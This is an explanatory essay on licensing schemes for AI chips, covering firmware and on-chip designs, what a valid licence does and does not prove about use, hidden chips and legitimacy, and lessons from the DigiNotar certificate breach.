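# What Hardware Licensing of AI Chips Can and Cannot Establish: Legitimate Permission, Actual Use and Hidden Equipment

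## What a compute licence is and what people hope it will show

A compute licence is a signed digital message that allows one AI chip to do a limited amount of work. Without a current licence, the chip runs slowly or not at all. Researchers and at least one American legislator have proposed such licences in recent years, mostly as a way for governments to keep some control over powerful chips after the manufacturer has sold them. A working scheme would enforce a permission without relying on the owner's good faith. Some supporters hope for more, including confidence that rival companies and countries are following the same rules.

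Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, all under a licensing scheme, and its operator has told the authorities that the chips only answer customers' questions to a chatbot. An inspector checks the 10,000 licences and finds that every signature is genuine and no licence has expired. This shows that the operator has permission to run those chips, but not that they are used only for the chatbot or that the site has no hidden chips, because a licence records only permission.

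### Chips, firmware and signatures

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by running huge quantities of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each batch. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. The same chips can do both, so an inspector cannot tell from the hardware in a data centre which one is happening.

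Engineers measure compute, the amount of calculation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of them per second in a number format common in training, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). If the data centre's 10,000 chips were H100s, they would need about 290 days to do that much training, and a cluster of 100,000 would need about 29 days.

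Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts it up and runs its basic functions. In a licensing scheme, either the firmware or a dedicated circuit checks for a licence and restricts the chip if there is none. The enforcement path runs from the issuer (the body that grants licences) through the licence to that firmware or circuit. A weakness in any part of this path can defeat it. For example, someone who can replace the firmware with a version that skips the check no longer needs a licence.

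The signature stops people from writing their own licences. The issuer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that the manufacturer builds into every chip. The issuer computes the signature from the licence's text and the private key, and the chip uses the public key to check that the signature matches that exact text. Changing the expiry date by one day makes the check fail, and there is no known practical way to work out the private key from the public one. If the text also names a single chip, a copy of the licence won't work on any other.

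A licence that passes this check is authentic, which establishes only that someone with access to the private key signed this text. The inspector with her 10,000 genuine signatures therefore knows that somebody used the issuer's key 10,000 times, but not why they did or whether they should have.

An export licence is a government's legal permission to ship goods abroad. It binds people and companies, whereas a compute licence acts on the chip itself and can run out long after the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a recent example of export licensing. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters of advanced chips need a US licence for data centres anywhere in the world that rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The licence governs the shipment, but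 the chips do not need it to run. If the buyer secretly resells them to a forbidden customer, the buyer has broken the law, but the chips still work as before.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

The inspector would like to draw four conclusions from her licences. In the table, a covered chip is one that contains the licence check and cannot work normally without passing it.

| Name | Claim | Test |
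|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | The chips ran only within a permission. | No covered chip did more work, or worked later, than an authentic licence for that chip allowed. |
| Legitimacy | The permission was legitimate. | A body entitled to grant the permission granted it, on true information and by proper procedure. |
| Workload | The chips did the work that the operator declared. | The calculations that ran on the chips match the operator's record of them. |
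| Completeness | No other relevant chips exist outside the scheme. | A full count of the chips able to break the rule would find none missing from the inspector's list. |

In the enforcement claim, "permission" covers only what a chip can check against a licence, namely which chip is licensed, how much work it may do and when the licence expires. A government may well attach other conditions in writing, such as "inference only". Whether the operator obeyed them falls under the workload claim, because a simple licence check does not distinguish between uses of the chip's arithmetic. Valid licences on file do not establish the enforcement claim, because a chip can have a valid licence even if someone has disabled its check.

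Any of the four claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the operator is a front for a buyer the government has barred, and it lied on its application. Every chip stops when its licence runs out, so the enforcement claim is true, but the licences should never have been issued, so the legitimacy claim is false. Or suppose the application was honest and the chips stay within their limits, but the operator trains a new model at night and leaves the training out of its log. The enforcement claim is still true, but the workload claim is false. Finally, suppose the 10,000 chips stay within their limits, but in a rented warehouse the same operator runs 3,000 others that were made before the scheme began and have no licence check. The enforcement claim is true for every covered chip, but the completeness claim is false.

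A licence can be illegitimate even when the claims about work and about other chips are true. For example, an official might take a bribe to license a training run that the rules forbid. If the operator declares the run openly and carries it out as declared, the workload claim is true even though the permission was corrupt. Similarly, a thief might copy the issuer's private key and sign licences for chips in a country where the authorities have registered every relevant chip. The thief has no authority to issue those licences, even though the register is complete.

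That leaves workload and completeness. An auditor could repeat samples of the logged work, get the recorded result every time, and correctly conclude that the log's entries are accurate, while the forbidden run takes place on unlisted chips in another country.

Some of the claims do support one another. Licences don't show what kind of work the chips do, but they can limit the amount. Suppose the 10,000 chips are licensed for only 30 days. Running without pause at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the 10²⁶ in the old reporting rule. (Lower-precision arithmetic might double the figure.) An inspector who could rely on enforcement and completeness would then know that nobody had carried out a run of 10²⁶ operations during the month, whatever the log recorded. But if the licences were renewed, the same chips could pass that threshold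 after four months, and the inspector would again need to know what they were doing.

### Where the idea came from

The current proposal goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Their "operating licenses" would make a chip's operation depend on a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The near-term aim was to enforce export controls. Smugglers were already moving AI chips, and a chip that needs renewal is worth much less to an unauthorised owner. They argued that better enforcement would let the United States replace sweeping controls, which hurt its own chip companies, with narrower ones aimed at particular users and uses. In the short term, a firmware update could link an early version of the licence to the terms of an export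 licence. In the longer term, they thought the same hardware could enforce international agreements on large-scale training. They estimated that leading firms could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months at best and four years at most.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues on hardware-enabled governance in the same year. Kulp then became one of the lead authors of the 2025 paper with O'Gara, writing in a personal capacity rather than for RAND. The paper grew out of a workshop in August 2024 and uses the term "offline licensing". O'Gara and colleagues say governments and AI developers may choose licences if the risks of AI become serious enough to justify them, or when dealing with parties they trust less. They want researchers to have the tool ready because hardware changes take years to reach production, but they leave the decision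 to use it to others. They hope licences will give governments and developers a firmer way to enforce safety standards. They also hope this capacity will build confidence in mutual compliance, making countries and companies more willing to cooperate.

The licence has a different purpose in each account. CNAS separated licensing from what it called verification, in which a chip's user makes a claim about the work done on it (such as the quantity of computation or the training data) and another party checks the claim. The licence was for cases where verification failed because the owner had acquired the chip illegally or refused a legally required check. CNAS also wanted a way to track who owns data-centre chips, and inspections where tampering was a concern. In this design, the licence is a sanction, and evidence about the work and about missing chips comes from other sources.

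Confidence in mutual compliance is a larger goal. A rival government could be fully convinced that every covered American chip complies with its licence and still not know what those chips are computing or whether other chips exist. O'Gara and colleagues do not expect licences alone to settle this, since they treat the verification of training and inference as a separate group of mechanisms. But it is easy to go from showing that a licence can be enforced to assuming that a rival can trust compliance, and to overlook that this trust also depends on the workload and completeness claims.

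Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former particle physicist, has added a political aim. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI safety researchers, he described licences that chip owners would have to renew about every six months with a body controlled by trusted democracies. He expects operators of large clusters to come under some duty to report what they do with them, and renewal would help enforce it, because an operator who stopped reporting would have to explain why before the chips could keep running. This would secure a report, but establishing whether the report is true would still require verifying the workload claim.

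Unusually, Foster also gives serious attention to legitimacy. Other democracies, he said, will not accept a US president deciding alone who may run AI chips. The issuers could therefore split the signing key, for instance among six countries that control parts of the chip supply chain, so that any four can grant a licence. No single government could then issue licences alone, and the loss of one (he mentioned Taiwan) would not stop the system. His ultimate aim is a negotiation. If chips need licences, international AI safety conferences would have to settle the conditions for getting one, and Foster thinks this would make the conferences begin to matter.

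### The law in December 2026

US legal and political news up to early December 2026 reports no rule in force that requires a licence to run a chip. The US rules in force cover exports, and the pending bill that comes closest to such a requirement is about where chips are located. Other governments may have introduced such a rule.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Foster planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from booting without a proper licence under export controls. Of these two measures, the Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, mandates only tracking. By his own account, time-limited licensing became a subject for study instead.

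The act is now close to passage, though it was not yet law when Bloomberg published Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on 4 December 2026. The article reports that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This would let the authorities locate a chip but not switch it off, as the Argentine news site Infobae pointed out in November.

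Foster announced plans for a follow-up licensing bill in an interview that *MIT Technology Review* published on 12 November 2026 as *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs such as the H100. Infobae adds that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

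So far this is one legislator's stated intention, and these second-hand accounts leave most of the design open. They do not specify who would issue the licences, whether chips inside the United States would need them, or what "connecting" means. That last point matters because a chip that cannot join a network is much less restricted than one that cannot start. The accounts also omit the split key from Foster's talk. Without it, or something like it, a US agency or the manufacturer would presumably hold the power to sign licences, and other countries would have to trust that every licence was legitimate.

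## How a chip checks its licence and what a running chip proves

An inspector can tell that a chip is running, for instance from the results it returns, but she can't see the licence check, which happens inside the chip. What she can conclude about licences therefore depends on how that check works. Two published designs, both by a co-author of O'Gara and colleagues' paper, are detailed enough to show this. One puts the check into firmware that existing chips might be able to run, and the other builds it into thousands of small circuits on a new chip.

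### A check in the firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest licence check that a manufacturer could ship within a year, ideally as an update to chips already in use. In this design, a chip runs normally if it has an allowance and does nothing otherwise.

The licence is a small file with three fields. A device ID identifies the one chip that may use it, a licence number distinguishes it from other licences, and an allowance sets how many clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The issuer signs all three fields together. Petrie counts cycles rather than arithmetic operations because every AI chip can count them and they follow running time closely, which keeps the rules simple. The file can travel over a network or on physical media,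 which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also envisages. The chip needs no internet connection, hence the name "offline licensing".

From power-on, the process runs as follows.

1. Start-up code checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware and that the firmware's version number is no lower than a minimum stored in the chip. Engineers call the signature check secure boot. The stored minimum can only rise, so the owner cannot go back to an older version that has no licence check.
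2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence with this chip's device ID, a licence number higher than any the chip has used before, and a sensible allowance (not a negative one, for example).
3. It tests the licence's signature against the issuer's public key, which is part of the firmware file.
4. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number in secure memory as used and then adds the allowance to a meter. The chip now works normally.
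5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks.
6. At zero the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence. If there is none, the chip sends an error message requesting more and performs no computation until a valid one arrives.

The firmware marks a licence as used before it adds the allowance, so an owner who cuts the power between the two steps loses a licence instead of gaining a free one. The manufacturer's signature on the firmware file also protects the issuer's public key, which is stored inside the file. If someone replaced that key with their own, the file would change and the chip would not start.

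Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. He does not specify a clock speed because his design is not tied to one chip. At an assumed 1.7 GHz (1.7 × 10⁹ cycles per second), the licence would last about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. A data centre with 10,000 chips in constant use would then need roughly 1,470 licences a day. Software could do most of the requesting and loading, but O'Gara and colleagues list as open questions how to run such a system across hundreds of thousands of chips and how large each allowance should be.

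The meter loses its contents when the power goes off, so a chip that restarts after two days forfeits the remaining 4.8 days. Preserving the unused time would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot. Petrie accepts the loss to keep the design simple.

The record of used licences is harder to do without. If the chip kept it in ordinary flash memory, an owner could restore an old copy and use the same licence again and again. Petrie therefore prefers fuses, which a chip can blow but never restore. Chips already use this kind of one-way counter to track the minimum firmware version, but they may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would cover about 680 days at 6.8 days per licence. For those bits to last five years, each licence would have to run for more than 18 days, and the issuer would then have to wait longer for a chip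 to stop.

The specimen licence runs out when the chip has used its cycles. It has no expiry date, so an unused copy works as well after a year as a new one. Other schemes add a time limit. In *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a licence carries both a budget and a time window, and the device halts when either runs out. A chip can enforce a date only if it has a clock that its owner cannot turn back.

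Petrie guessed that a manufacturer could do this in three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and a year for deployment. He thought the job was probably simpler than the limits Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes secure boot and protection against older firmware. He inferred from this that the chip has the necessary secure memory, but could not tell how much of it is free.

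### Thousands of locks on one chip

Anyone who defeats a chip's single firmware check can use the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed spreading thousands of "security blocks" across each new chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data within the chip, and performs it only while the block has its own allowance. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, and repeat the work on each chip.

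A block first generates a random number that it will use only once. The chip sends this number to the issuer, probably through the owner, and the issuer signs a licence for that number alone. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit and adds the licensed amount to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero the block stops its part of the chip. With a thousand blocks per chip, the 10,000-chip data centre would need ten million of these licences at every renewal.

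The random number does the work of the record of used licences, because an old licence answers an old number. Petrie estimates the chance of an accidental repeat by supposing a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That makes 3.65 × 10¹² past licences, against 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible numbers, so a new number has roughly a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of matching an old one. (The paper puts it at 1 in 10²⁵, after a tenfold slip in counting the licences, which makes no practical difference.)

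The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip stolen from a warehouse does nothing until someone licenses it. This makes the system a dead man's switch, a control that shuts a machine down when a signal stops arriving, as a train brakes when the driver lets go of a handle. A thief can easily block signals to the chip, but that doesn't give it the licence it needs to run. Petrie rejects an ordinary off-switch, which would need a command from the issuer, because no such command can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline.

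The issuer stops a chip by declining to renew its licence, but the chip keeps running until its allowance is used up. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt legitimate users, but this also means that a refusal takes days to stop a chip.

The blocks should take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie puts a complete block at under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would have 400 million transistors, or about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of twenty proposed hardware mechanisms, describes the 40,000 figure as tight. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting the circuit against physical interference takes extra area, power and design effort, which the estimate mostly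 leaves out. Even if the blocks were several times larger, together they would occupy only a few per cent of the chip, so the more serious doubt is whether such small blocks can resist physical interference.

Petrie's design exists only on paper, and he names several unsolved engineering problems. Placing thousands of blocks would complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong. Each round of requests sends about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which could worry data centre operators who isolate their machines to prevent leaks. He would mix several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that a single mathematical or design flaw would not defeat them all. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and the new chips would then take years to replace those already in use.

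### Slowing a chip down

The RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, as O'Gara and colleagues summarise it, divides a licensing system into a licence, a meter and a "throttling action". The meter could count clock cycles, arithmetic operations, data moving to and from memory, traffic between chips, or energy. The throttling action is what the chip does when it has no valid licence, which could be to stop completely or only to slow down. In the RAND version, according to Ansari, the chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

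Chip companies already sell something similar. Intel On Demand charges customers to unlock features on processors they already own. Nvidia licenses software that lets several virtual machines share a graphics processor. Without a licence, according to the *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for an older version of the software, the display updates at most three times a second and CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computation on its chips, is off. These products show that licensing can work commercially with customers who mostly mean to pay, but not that it would stop an owner who could gain a billion dollars by cheating.

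If a renewal arrives late, slowing the chips causes less disruption than stopping them, but it leaves unlicensed users with some computing power. At 1 per cent of full speed, the data centre's 10,000 H100s would equal 100 at full speed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, those 100 would need about 32 years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the old US reporting rule. A million chips slowed to 1 per cent would need less than four months. A fallback speed that is harmless in one data centre might therefore be too high for a country's whole stock of chips.

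*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for still finer control, with hardware that slows AI work by degrees. It objects to shutting down a whole chip because not every threat requires it and other jobs on the same system would suffer. Most licensing proposals deal with people who should not have the chip, whereas this paper deals with the threat from an advanced AI model running on a chip whose owner is entitled to it. A licence offers little protection against that threat, because the chip doing the dangerous work would have a valid one.

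### How ready the pieces are

Ansari rates each mechanism as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". On-chip off-switches, on-chip meters and hardware-enforced licensing are all rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. In a related mechanism, an authority periodically renews a signed certificate held by a processor on the chip. Ansari rates this "near-term" if it builds on the security features that chips already have, but "requires R&D" if it must withstand determined attackers.

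Ansari based these ratings on published literature rather than tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The ratings are good evidence that no one had publicly demonstrated such a system by April 2026, but weaker evidence about how hard it would be to build. Petrie's estimate of three months for a proof of concept assumed that a manufacturer would want to try. Ansari also repeats the CNAS authors' estimate that, once the hardware is ready, it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

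The two ratings for certificates also reflect a difference in purpose. The H100's security features keep cloud customers who share a machine from seeing each other's data. The RAND report warns that these features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. In a licensing scheme, the attacker may be the person who physically holds the chip.

### From a running chip to a licence

Suppose these engineering problems are solved and the inspector finds a chip running at full speed. She would like to reason that, because the chip ran, it must have held an authentic licence. To reach the full enforcement claim, she also wants to conclude that it did no more work than the licence allowed. The argument needs five premises:

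1. The chip is running the intended firmware, unaltered.
2. Its identity is unique, and it cannot accept the same licence twice.
3. Only the issuer can sign with the issuer's private key.
4. The meter is honest, and the chip really halts when it reaches zero.
5. No useful part of the chip can work without the check (there are no ungated circuits).

The words "at full speed" matter because a chip with RAND's fallback still runs, but slowly, without a licence. To use the argument on such a chip, the inspector has to measure how fast it is working, not just check that it is on.

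If someone has altered the firmware to skip the licence check, a running chip does not prove that it has a licence. Secure boot prevents this only while the manufacturer's signing key stays secret and no employee puts a back door into an official release. An accidental flaw in a release could also let owners avoid the check. Because a chip accepts any signed version at or above its stored minimum, owners could exploit the flaw indefinitely on every chip whose minimum has not been raised above that release. Petrie wants chips to prove that they have raised the minimum by attestation, a signed report from a device about its own state. In the design with security blocks, the inspector instead relies on the factory to have built the circuits as designed. To check this, Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips.

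If owners can change device IDs, a thousand chips can share one ID and one licence. Every chip would pass the check because the licence is authentic, but an inspector would be wrong to conclude that each chip had its own. Similarly, if the record of used numbers is easy to reset, an owner can reuse one authentic licence on a single chip for years.

Someone who steals the issuer's signing key can produce authentic licences that the issuer has no record of. A running chip then still proves that it had an authentic licence, but an inspector can no longer conclude that the issuer decided to let it run.

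If the meter gives false readings, the chip may well have started with a proper licence and then done far more work than it allowed. Petrie proposes taking several readings and imposing a penalty, such as cancelling the remaining allowance, if they disagree. Existing chips are a poor basis for such a meter. The H100 already counts operations and data transfers, but Ansari notes that engineers designed those counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. Even an accurate meter is useless if the chip rarely compares the reading with the allowance, or if someone has disabled the mechanism that halts the chip.

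An owner might evade the licence check by rewriting a job to use only circuits that no security block controls. The chip could then do useful work without a licence, even with genuine firmware and an accurate meter. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to ensure that every path for calculation or data passes through several security blocks. The equivalent in the firmware design is to tie the usage check to operations that the chip must perform often and that are hard to switch off.

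Physical attacks can undermine several of these premises at once, since an owner with the chip in a laboratory can interfere with its circuits. Ansari expects commercial firms to rely mostly on software attacks, well-funded groups outside government to manage selective physical attacks, and states with specialised laboratories to be capable of almost anything on a single chip. But physical attacks are slow and have to be repeated for every chip, and a large training run needs thousands. Petrie likewise sets the goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

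The inspector may therefore trust the argument more for a whole data centre than for any one chip in it, at least where laboratory attacks are the concern. But a firmware flaw, a stolen key or a back door added at the factory could compromise every chip of the same type at once, without extra effort for each chip, so checking more of them would not reassure her.

All five premises also have to be true at the same time. An inspector who was 95 per cent sure of each, and treated them as independent, could be only 77 per cent sure of all five. There is no working prototype to test, so nobody has the data to say whether 95 per cent is too high or too low.

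### Licences that nobody used

An issued licence does not prove that the chip ran, because the owner may have saved it for later. If the operator of the 10,000 chips obtains enough licences to run them all for a year but switches every chip off for half of that time, it ends the year with enough unused licences to run them all at full speed for another six months. The chips will accept the saved licences as long as the operator uses them in order, since each chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used.

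Stockpiling like this could undermine what some supporters most want from licensing, which is a way for governments to halt dangerous AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls this a "controllable pause button". If governments stopped issuing licences now, this data centre could keep running for half a year. Petrie proposes that issuers require a chip to attest that it has used its old licences before they grant new ones. The reserve could then never exceed one batch, though the issuer would have to trust the chip's report.

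The random-number design makes it harder to stockpile licences, because each licence works only for a block's current number. An owner could still load each licence as soon as it arrives and let the allowance build up inside the block, unless the design caps it. But the block loses that reserve when the power goes off, so the reserve is awkward to keep and can't travel with a smuggled chip.

Even a used licence does not show that the chip did all the work the licence allowed. In the firmware design, the meter counts clock cycles, which can continue while the chip is idle. A restart also erases any remaining allowance. The record of used licences would therefore look the same for a chip that trained a model all week and one that sat idle.

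### Chips that stop asking

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 chips stop requesting licences. They may be switched off, broken, or held by a thief who cannot run them. A network fault may have cut them off from the issuer, or the owner may be using saved licences. Or someone may have defeated the licence check, and the chips are running without needing the issuer. The issuer receives no requests in any of these cases, so it cannot tell from the missing requests alone which one has occurred.

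If all five premises hold, the issuer does not need to know why a chip has stopped requesting licences. Like a dead man's switch, the licence check ensures that the chip stops once it has used up its remaining allowance and any licences in reserve. But the absence of requests is not evidence that the premises hold, because a chip on which someone has defeated the check would not need new licences either.

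The inspector can at least calculate the worst case. If all 200 chips were running outside the check at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, or 6 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold. Reaching the threshold in a year would take about 3,200 silent chips. She might reasonably wait for an explanation of the 200, but 3,000 would warrant a visit.

For cases where other verification gives too little assurance, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, describes powering the hardware off and continuously verifying that it stays off. It also credits firmware licensing with reducing inspectors' ongoing work. Licensing does reduce that work when inspectors trust the licence check, but when they doubt it, someone still has to visit to confirm that the chips are off.

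Steady licence requests are not much more informative. In the firmware design, an owner requests a licence by sending in a device ID, and anyone who has recorded the ID can do that even after the chip has broken or left the country. Petrie acknowledges that smuggled chips could keep running on false applications, and he wants unannounced inspections partly to find out which chips are missing. The security blocks store no secret key, so there is none to steal, but this also means that a block cannot sign its request. Unless another part of the chip signs it, the issuer cannot distinguish a real block's random number from one the operator made up. A licence for an invented number would not run any chip, but it would inflate the issuer's count of working chips. A careful cheat who had defeated the licence check would also keep requesting licences to look normal.

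### A limit on the work

If the premises hold, issued licences do put an upper limit on the work, as in the earlier example of chips licensed for 30 days. With licences that count clock cycles, the limit for a group of identical chips is as follows:

total work ≤ (cycles on all licences issued to them) × (most operations per cycle).

An H100 running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 1.7 GHz performs about 590,000 operations per cycle, so one of Petrie's example licences covers at most 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 170,000 licences, or 17 for each of the 10,000 chips. If the issuer's register shows that it has granted only 100,000 since the scheme began, those chips cannot have completed that run, even if they did nothing else. Changing the clock speed does not alter the limit, because a slower chip takes longer to use up a licence but does proportionally less work per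 second. Lower-precision arithmetic raises it, so the issuer has to calculate with the fastest arithmetic that counts under the rule.

Suppose instead that the register shows 300,000 licences. The limit is then about 1.8 × 10²⁶, so the inspector can no longer rule out the run, but she has no evidence that it happened. If the operator used every licence for training and achieved 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, as a well-run training job might, the actual total would be about 7 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold. The total could also be close to zero, or come from many small jobs for different customers, since the limit covers every kind of work.

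To limit the work done in a given month, the issuer has to count any licences left unspent from earlier months, and without attestation it may not know how many there are. Under RAND's version, it also has to count the work that chips can do without a licence. For the 10,000 chips at 1 per cent speed, that is up to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations a year.

The limit is only as reliable as the match between the register and the chips. If a thousand chips share a device ID, the register shows one thousandth of the work they could have done. Licences signed with a stolen key and chips built without the check do not appear in the register.

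## Why a correctly signed licence may still be illegitimate

An inspector can use the issuer's register to put an upper limit on how much work the licensed chips have done, but not to tell whether the issuer should have granted the licences. In a footnote to his design with security blocks, Petrie places authorisation decisions outside the paper's scope, naming domestic regulators or countries in an international agreement as possible decision-makers. An engineer can reasonably leave the choice open, because the circuit works the same way whoever holds the key. But nothing in the chip supports the claim that a licence is legitimate, so the inspector has to look for evidence elsewhere.

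### Authentic, valid, lawful, legitimate

Authenticity concerns only the signature. A licence is procedurally valid if the issuer followed its own steps, with the right official reviewing the application and the office recording the decision. It is lawful if the law gave the issuer the power to decide and the decision stayed within that power. Legitimacy also requires that the decision was based on true information and made by a body entitled to make it.

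An auditor can check most of these conditions against documents, but whether a body is "entitled" is harder to establish. A statute can give a body the legal power, but people may still doubt that the right body has it, especially if they live in another country and had no part in passing the statute.

Fabienne Peter's entry on political legitimacy in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* distinguishes a descriptive sense of legitimacy from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if the people it governs believe it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it must actually have that right. A licensing office could use an opinion survey to find out whether it is legitimate in Weber's sense, but it would need a moral argument to establish whether it is legitimate in the normative sense.

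In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate for you if following its directives helps you act on the reasons you already have better than you would by judging each case yourself. Suppose a laboratory has good reason not to train a system that could cause a catastrophe, but knows little about what its rivals have found in their own tests. A regulator that receives safety results from every laboratory may know better when training should stop. On Raz's view, it would then have legitimate authority over the laboratory on this subject. It might have none over a hospital abroad that uses similar chips to read scans, because legitimacy, on his view, can vary by person and subject.

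Allen Buchanan, in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), was more concerned with when an institution may use force. He considers an institution legitimate if it is morally justified in making and enforcing rules, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey it. It must do a credible job of protecting the basic rights of the people under its power and respect those rights in how it works. It must also be democratic where that is possible. A panel of unelected experts with an excellent record might therefore pass Raz's test but fail Buchanan's.

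The table applies the four terms to five licences.

| Case | Authentic | Procedurally valid | Lawful | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief signs with a stolen key | Yes | No | No | No |
| The owner lies on the application | Yes | Yes, on the issuer's side | Usually not | No |
| The licensed firm rents its chips to another | Yes | Yes, for the original use | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer |
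| An official takes a bribe or gives in to a threat | Yes | Only on paper | No | No |
| An official decides on a whim, within the law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The chip runs in all five cases, because its check covers only the "authentic" column.

### A stolen key

Someone who steals the issuer's private key can give each chip a licence with that chip's device ID, an unused number and a valid signature. The only way to detect the problem is to check the issuer's records, which contain no decision to grant that licence.

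In the firmware design, each chip stores the number of the last licence it used, which the inspector can compare with the issuer's register. If the register shows that the issuer granted a chip licences 1 to 40, and the chip attests that it has used number 57, someone else signed at least one of its licences. This check would miss a forgery that copied a genuine number and raised the allowance, so the chip would have to report its allowances too. The security blocks keep no record of old licences when they use random numbers, so the inspector would have to compare each chip's running time with the amount the issuer had licensed.

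Petrie suggests keeping the keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key, and giving different batches of chips different keys. If a million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 of them. Both measures help, but an intruder who can operate a module can use it to sign licences without extracting the key.

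In July 2011 an intruder took over the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that signed certificates for websites, and made them issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for google.com. A web certificate links a site's name to a public key, and a browser accepts it if a company on the browser's trusted list has signed it. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in, counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses.

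DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and did not tell the public. The fraud came out in late August because Google had built a list of its own sites' real keys into the Chrome browser, and an Iranian user reported the resulting warning. Fox-IT also found serial numbers on DigiNotar's systems that matched no known certificate, so nobody could be sure how many false certificates existed.

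Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, and published the specification in 2013. A company that signs a certificate submits it to a log from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed. The log operator returns a signed receipt, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates without such receipts. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

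A licensing scheme could copy this. An offline chip can't read a log, but it can check the signature on a receipt from the log. A thief with the issuer's key would then also need the log operator's key, or would have to enter the forged licence in the log, where other people could find it. Issuers, auditors and other governments would have to search for such forgeries. Google had good reason to look for false Google certificates, but the owner of a chip that runs on a forged licence has no reason to complain.

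Dropping a compromised signer would be harder for chips than it was for browsers. Browser users accepted the update that removed DigiNotar because it protected them. Petrie's security blocks have the public key wired into the circuit, so if someone stole the matching private key, the blocks would accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips lasted. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could release an update with a new key, but an owner who was buying licences from the thief would not install it.

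### A false application

Petrie suggests that applicants for licences could state the chips' owner, purpose and location, in the simplest case by email. The chip does not check these statements. If a smuggler sells 500 chips to a barred buyer and keeps applying as though they were still in the declared warehouse, each licence will have the right device ID and the issuer will have followed its procedure.

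To expose a lie in a licence application, the issuer needs evidence that comes from someone other than the applicant. Inspectors making an unannounced visit might find empty racks. Shipping documents, company registers and bank transfers might show that the chips changed hands.

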